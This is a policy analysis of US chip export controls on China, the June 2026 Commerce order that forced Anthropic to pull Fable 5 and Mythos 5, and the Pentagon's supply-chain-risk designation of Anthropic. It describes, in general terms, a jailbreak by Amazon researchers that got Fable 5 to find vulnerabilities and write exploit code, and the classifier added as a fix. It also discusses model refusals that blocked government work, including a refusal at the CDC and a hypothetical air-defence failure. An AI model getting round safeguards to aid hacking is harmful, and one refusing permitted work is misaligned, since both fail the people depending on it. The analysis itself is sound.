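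Data from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Adding these figures to the others could count some chips twice, because a parent company in Beijing may be remotely using chips that its subsidiary bought in Malaysia.

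It is hard to say how far export controls have slowed Chinese models. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026. But that gap also reflects money, data, skill and what Chinese firms learn from American models, and it doesn't show what would happen under strict controls. In November a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, those models show what Chinese developers can do when they can get around the controls.

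If remote access supplies a quarter of China's computing power and the November rule removes all of it, the remaining stock has to grow by a third to make up the loss. By a rough calculation, that takes about five months if the stock doubles every year, and a little over three if it triples. At the end of 2027, with remote access supplying a third of the total, it would take four to seven months. These estimates are probably too high for the country as a whole, since BIS may grant licences and customers can move to data centres in the United States, but they may be too low for the leading developers, because the chips they rent abroad are better than those they can lawfully buy at home.

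Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. He had some reason to exaggerate, but his competitors' spending on rented chips supports his claim.

### Delay now, competition later?

Opponents argue that export controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. Benjamin Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said in TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* that controls would slow some countries' use of the best chips in the short term but lead them to develop their own hardware and software in the long term. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research similarly predicted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom* that the November rule would cause a severe short-term shortage for Chinese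 technology companies and a long-term push to separate from American suppliers.

Huawei is the best evidence that export controls can strengthen China's own chip industry. Three years after it lost access to TSMC, it sold a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory, and it has become China's leading designer of AI chips. Without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have bought more chips from Nvidia, leaving Huawei with fewer orders and less experience.

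Supporters of the controls can reply that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the 2022 rules, so continued American sales would not have ended the effort. The controls on machines also limit how quickly substitutes can appear. Chipmakers can work around the lack of extreme ultraviolet equipment only up to a point, and every year of delay matters when the leaders' computing power grows several-fold. Because lithography machines cannot be downloaded, they are easier to contain than encryption, which spread as published mathematics despite American efforts to contain it in the 1990s.

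The January 2026 policy was partly meant to reduce China's incentive to replace American chips with its own. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). The hope was that Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia's chips would keep writing software for them. But this works only if Beijing allows the purchases. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. If Beijing is turning away chips that its own companies want, it has already chosen to replace them, and more generous American licences are unlikely to change its mind.

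On this evidence, the controls delay Chinese developers by months rather than years, and they strengthen Chinese chipmakers over a longer period. Whether the delay is worth the added competition depends on how soon frontier AI becomes important. If it becomes decisive for military or economic power within a few years, a delay of some months could be valuable even if China later makes excellent chips. If the important uses take decades to develop, the United States will have given up chip customers for a temporary lead.

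### Who holds the lever?

Companies can influence whether the government uses its power. Nvidia and Oracle opposed the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration abandoned it amid protests from industry and American allies. Nvidia also opposed limits on data centres abroad, but the government imposed them in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the rule appeared, after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* (황 [Hwang], 2026), a Korean news report, cites an analysis by The Information that the planned rule might be a sign of Nvidia's declining influence in Washington. The plan described in the report covered seven countries, but the final rule covered five, leaving out Norway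 and South Africa.

The Commerce Department seems to have been reluctant to issue the rule. When its Bureau of Industry and Security announced it (BIS, 2026), the bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Companies that successfully lobby one department may still face rules written by another.

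Governments depend on companies to carry out export rules. A chip seller must now find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide this information, the seller must assume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to ask, but they rely on answers from operators who do not want to lose customers. TSMC's experience shows how such checks can fail. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. An intermediary had placed the order. A few months later, BIS introduced new screening procedures for chip factories in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

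The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few resources to check compliance itself. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the agency's budget increase for the year included at least $10 million for enforcement. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, $10 million would buy about 286 chips with their servers, too few to reach the new threshold.

Foreign governments help enforce US export rules. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had data-centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so it had much to lose from a dispute with either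 China or the United States. It cooperated with the United States, which controlled the supply of chips.

Besides refusing imports, Beijing can retaliate against American restrictions in other industries. Licence rules therefore give Washington less control than their text suggests, because a president can trade them away. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers of everything from cars to missiles need, and it tightened its export controls on them shortly before trade talks with the United States. After the talks, BIS suspended the blacklist extension for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

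The US government can therefore quickly deny advanced chips to particular foreign buyers, even if everyone in the supply chain objects. But it needs help from the sellers and from governments such as Malaysia's to keep the restrictions tight for long, and each refusal leads to lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

### What chip control leaves alone

Chip controls limit how large a developer's next training run can be and how many users it can serve, but the developer keeps the models it has already trained. When the United States tightened the rules on Chinese firms' overseas units in May, it did not cut off servicing for running data centres or order them to stop using their chips. Even if it had, Kimi K3's weights would have remained on the machines of everyone who downloaded them after July.

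The Diffusion Rule separately controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, through a new control list entry, 4E091, and an accompanying foreign direct product rule. A developer would have needed a licence, or an exemption, to send such weights to a data centre abroad. The November rule deleted both the entry and the product rule. The government had never enforced them, so the deletion changed little in practice, but American export law no longer has a standing control specifically for model weights. BIS can still attach conditions about models to chip licences. Under the January policy, for example, Mayer Brown notes that exporters must in some cases verify a commitment that there will be no undisclosed transfer of weights. BIS can also order a named company to obtain a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June.

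Hardware export rules give the United States more power over foreign developers than over its own. Amazon needs no export licence for chips it keeps in Indiana, and the rules don't limit what Anthropic can train on them.

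## Can a government withdraw a model it did not build?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against a domestic developer, Anthropic, by treating foreigners' use of the company's two newest models as an export and requiring a licence for it. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody within seven hours.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5, the public version, blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 blocked fewer so that Anthropic's partners could use it to find and fix software flaws.

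Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model Anthropic had released to the general public. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters, the government had then approved the release.

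Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If officials first contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, as Reuters' account suggests, the company had at most a few hours to consider the request.

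Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

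On Monday Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July.

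### How access became an export

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. This "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public rules have often followed. The letter to Anthropic had the same form but covered every foreign person in the world.

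The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used it before. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

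The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". If an American factory shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, whatever their country of birth.

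Lawyers have questioned whether export law fits an AI model that people use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and that Lutnick did not identify what that something was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a model's output might be information someone needs to use hacking tools, which export law already covers. But the order applied to the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

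The claim that access is an export is harder to defend. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the weights stay on the servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use is not an export, and that advice was still on its website in June. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The department could point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. However, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay sees no reason to treat distillation differently. The House of Representatives evidently thought BIS needed more authority, since it passed the Remote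 Access Security Act in January.

Using section 744.22 is also a problem because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick required a licence for every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

On balance, the legal theory is plausible for foreign employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected. No court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It filed its complaint on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls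 in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. The order lasted eighteen days, which is usually too short a time for a judge to rule.

### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Many requests don't come from an identifiable person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* mentions sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that send prompts to a model automatically. A US firm might also use one account for staff from a dozen countries. The order was already in force and breaking it carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason to turn the models off for everyone.

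Reddie suggests the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did give American customers a reason to complain to Washington. But the arrangement of 26 June supports Anthropic's explanation. Lutnick approved whole organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort individual users by nationality.

Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped to build. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a ban could exclude the researchers needed to repair the flaw, and that a lasting one would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick's second letter exempted these employees, but only for Mythos 5, so for four days they were formally allowed to use the version with fewer safeguards while still barred from the one with more.

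The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but it also counted as a foreign body under the order. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

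Technical difficulty does not explain all of this. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. When the government could choose organisations one by one, its first list still included no foreign ones.

### What the government obtained

The June case is strong evidence that a government can stop a model it did not build. Anthropic refused a request to pause, then obeyed an order it objected to on the same day. The order did little immediate harm to the government because most of the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. A long ban would have done more harm. Rozenshtein thought that both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a prolonged dispute could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The case is therefore much weaker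 evidence that the state could sustain a ban for a year than that it can impose one for a few weeks.

The order gave officials no power to build or run a model, and it left Anthropic's American employees free to continue their research. Chatham House argues that restricting models around the time of release does not slow frontier development.

The government could not change the model, but it could make Anthropic's access to the market depend on a change. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and replies and blocks suspicious ones. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the relaunch some users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocked answers to basic biology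 questions.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, engineers to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of joint work, so it isn't clear how much the order added. Still, a government that can stop a product can bargain over matters it cannot manage itself, provided the developer is able to do what the government asks. If Anthropic had found no repair, officials could only have kept the model off the market or backed down.

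Other developers took notice. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before offering it more widely. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and there is no public sign that it received an order. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that do not follow the voluntary procedure in the president's June order.

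### Who knew whether Fable 5 was dangerous?

Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, but they learned of the flaw from Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and its cloud provider, and also develops its own models. Amazon's motives are unclear, but as an investor it had little to gain from a shutdown.

The two sides described the same finding differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

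Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The test is sensible because if a freely available model can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 gives defenders almost no protection against that technique. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the other models' success on these examples doesn't rule out that a variant of the technique could unlock something worse.

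The government has not published its own technical case. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own evaluators thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order. Generally strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, so both positions could be true, but officials have not shown that this gap was serious.

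The repair also depended on Anthropic, since nobody else could readily build and install a new classifier in its service. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI could usefully check such a claim, but the figure covers only one technique and is little guide to how well the system would withstand the next one.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's argument about this particular flaw. But that assessment relies largely on Anthropic's own tests, and officials may have had classified information that supported the opposite conclusion.

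### A private letter or a public process

Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay earlier that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar process in which the government could block a model that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

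Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the order. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. A foreign intelligence service that has already used the model to find a way into a power grid will still know it after a court rules. Public consultation can take months, and a detailed notice about the flaw could teach attackers how to use it.

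These are good reasons for acting quickly and for withholding details at the start. They don't explain why the government published neither its assessment nor the conditions for lifting the order once Anthropic had blocked the technique. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Representative Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked twelve questions, including when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide on restoring access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that an is-informed letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

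Secrecy also made it difficult to tell a safety decision from a hostile one. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard that applied to every developer would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss. By August a group of senators was calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

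Sacks opposed formal licensing because he expected the largest laboratories to capture the regulator and shut out smaller competitors. Mayer Brown suggests a less drastic option, in which BIS would define the worrying abilities in a holding category that export law already provides for new technologies, so that all developers would know the threshold. Congress could also keep the fast letter but make it expire after a few weeks unless officials justified it to a judge, who could hear classified evidence in private. This would preserve the speed the security argument requires and prevent an unexplained order from lasting indefinitely.

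### Open weights and developers that leave

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track a machine by its serial number but can't track software. The June order is a counterexample because Fable 5 was software that customers could reach only through servers where Anthropic could disable it.

An open-weight model has no such point of control once its developer has published it. An is-informed letter could stop an American company from uploading the weights, and the legal argument would be stronger than it was against Anthropic, since a foreigner who downloads the weights receives the technology itself. After the upload, the order would be nearly useless, because others would have copies and export law has an exception for widely disseminated software.

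A Lawfare columnist thought it fairly likely that open models would match Mythos 5 within a year or two. If so, withdrawing a closed model only gives defenders more time, and the June order also stopped defenders from using Mythos 5.

No frontier developer is known to have tried to escape an order by moving abroad. The weights would be easy to move physically, but sending them abroad would be an export, and the June order required a licence for that. The order also covered re-export, so a copy already in London would have needed a licence before it went on to Dubai. The developer would have to replace data centres that took years to build, and the new ones would need chips that are subject to American export rules anywhere in the world. Employees who stayed behind could still be prosecuted in the United States.

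Relocation would have to be well under way before the government objected, and even then the new host state would have coercive powers of its own. A credible threat to leave might still help the developer in negotiations, because Washington wants to keep the industry at home. But relocating would take years, and Anthropic had less than a day in June.

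## Can a government use procurement to change a developer's terms?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon. The military had wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for any purpose the law allowed, and Anthropic had insisted on two exceptions. In this dispute the government was the customer, and it tried to use procurement, its power to choose what it buys and from whom, to make Anthropic change its terms.

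### From a contract to an ultimatum

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

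The rules for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, for example. But Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

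Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he objected that AI lets a government do things that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency could have a model assemble millions of scattered records, each lawful to hold, into profiles of every resident.

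On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei in person that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

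At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments already relying on them six months to do so. Just over an hour after the order, Hegseth barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

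### One dispute, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and won in one of them. The law Judge Lin considered, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed this risk to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies to "any person", not only to an adversary. Its list of risks covers sabotage, malicious additions to a product and the extraction of data, and ends with a catch-all for anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" the product, as quoted in National Law Review. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate".

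| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly limiting a model's use count? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
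| Failure to follow required procedure | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it could not trust a company that had criticised it so openly. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department's conduct also undercut its claim of danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

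Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA, they took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, whatever its motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". The majority also excused the department's failure to give advance notice, reasoning that a reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

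Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from subversion, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

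Henderson's reading is probably better. The word "otherwise" ties "manipulate" to the hostile acts listed before it, and if "manipulate" means only "arrange, operate, or control", almost every supplier that designs a product manipulates it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other, and presumably intended a difference.

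On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected to the lack of notice and said the court had ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not decided. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

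### What a developer controls after delivery

In his memorandum of 2 March, the main justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government never rebutted that evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the department or to one of its main contractors, it can't see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The Pentagon therefore could not lose Claude overnight the way Fable 5's customers lost their model in June.

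In April the appeals judges told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government later dropped the claim about interference after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

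When a developer trains a model to refuse a task, the refusal is in the weights, so every copy contains it. The decision the developer made months earlier takes effect whenever a user asks for that task. Similarly, a driver can't exceed a car's factory-set speed limit, even though the manufacturer can't reach the car once it has left the showroom.

The Pentagon could therefore keep running the version of Claude it had, and Anthropic could neither stop it nor take the model back. But only Anthropic could build the next version. To remove a trained refusal without Anthropic's help, the department needed weights it could alter and staff who knew how to retrain the model without damaging it. Any government that buys a model in this form depends on the developer for new versions.

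Testing gives the buyer some protection. If tests show that a new version refuses too much, the department can keep the old one, though it then misses the improvements. Testers can also miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, and a military operation may involve some that nobody thought to test. Judge Lin pointed out that the department's record did not address its ability to test models before deployment or explain why such tests would fail to find hidden problems.

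The majority was right that training gives a developer lasting influence, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic poses a special danger. The two disputed limits were promises in a usage policy, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on Claude Gov. The refusal that government lawyers cited most often in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Every other developer shapes its models through training too, so a rival that signed the Pentagon's clause would have just as much influence over what it delivered. The department could sue if the rival broke its promise, but it would still depend on how the rival trained the model.

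### A small contract and a long reach

The contract gave the Pentagon little financial leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years. In the third quarter of 2026, when both courts ruled, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $200 million every 26 hours. Its revenue was much lower when it signed the contract in July 2025. But even at a twentieth of the 2026 rate, or $3.4 billion a year, the contract's $100 million a year would have been about 3% of revenue.

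The designation cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The company has said that it lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. As a party to the lawsuit, Anthropic has reason to give a high figure, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value, and most of it would have to come from customers other than the Pentagon.

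The law extends to such customers when they work for the Pentagon. According to Mondaq (2026), once a contracting officer applies the § 4713 order to a contract, neither the contractor nor its subcontractors may use Anthropic's products to perform it. The contractor must also make a "reasonable inquiry" before declaring that it will not use them. If a company makes both missiles and passenger jets, its missile engineers would have to stop using Claude for the Pentagon contract, but its airliner division could carry on. The company might still drop Claude everywhere to avoid having to prove that the two divisions were separate.

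Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military suppliers, from renting computers to Anthropic. The government would have been using its purchases to threaten Anthropic's access to the computers it trains its models on, a far stronger threat than cancelling a $200 million contract. Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority for this boycott. Section 3252 lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not forbid contractors to do unrelated business with that supplier.

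A government also finds it hard to exclude a supplier whose newest model does something it badly wants done. Within weeks of the designation, officials were talking to Anthropic about Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. News reports in the court record indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model in the spring.

Excluding Anthropic was easier because the Pentagon had another supplier. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include it. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His view needs some discounting, because OpenAI had just taken his company's place. Some OpenAI and Google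 employees nevertheless filed briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case is easiest to see in an emergency. Suppose an air-defence crew uses Claude to sort incoming targets, and the model declines to answer. The crew would have seconds to act and no time to negotiate with Anthropic. Katsas described this kind of failure when he wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports in the case identified, according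 to RedState, as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use, but a commander could still wonder whether Anthropic would object to the next one.

Another argument, based on democracy, is that voters can replace a president and Congress can restrict what the military does, but neither has such power over Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

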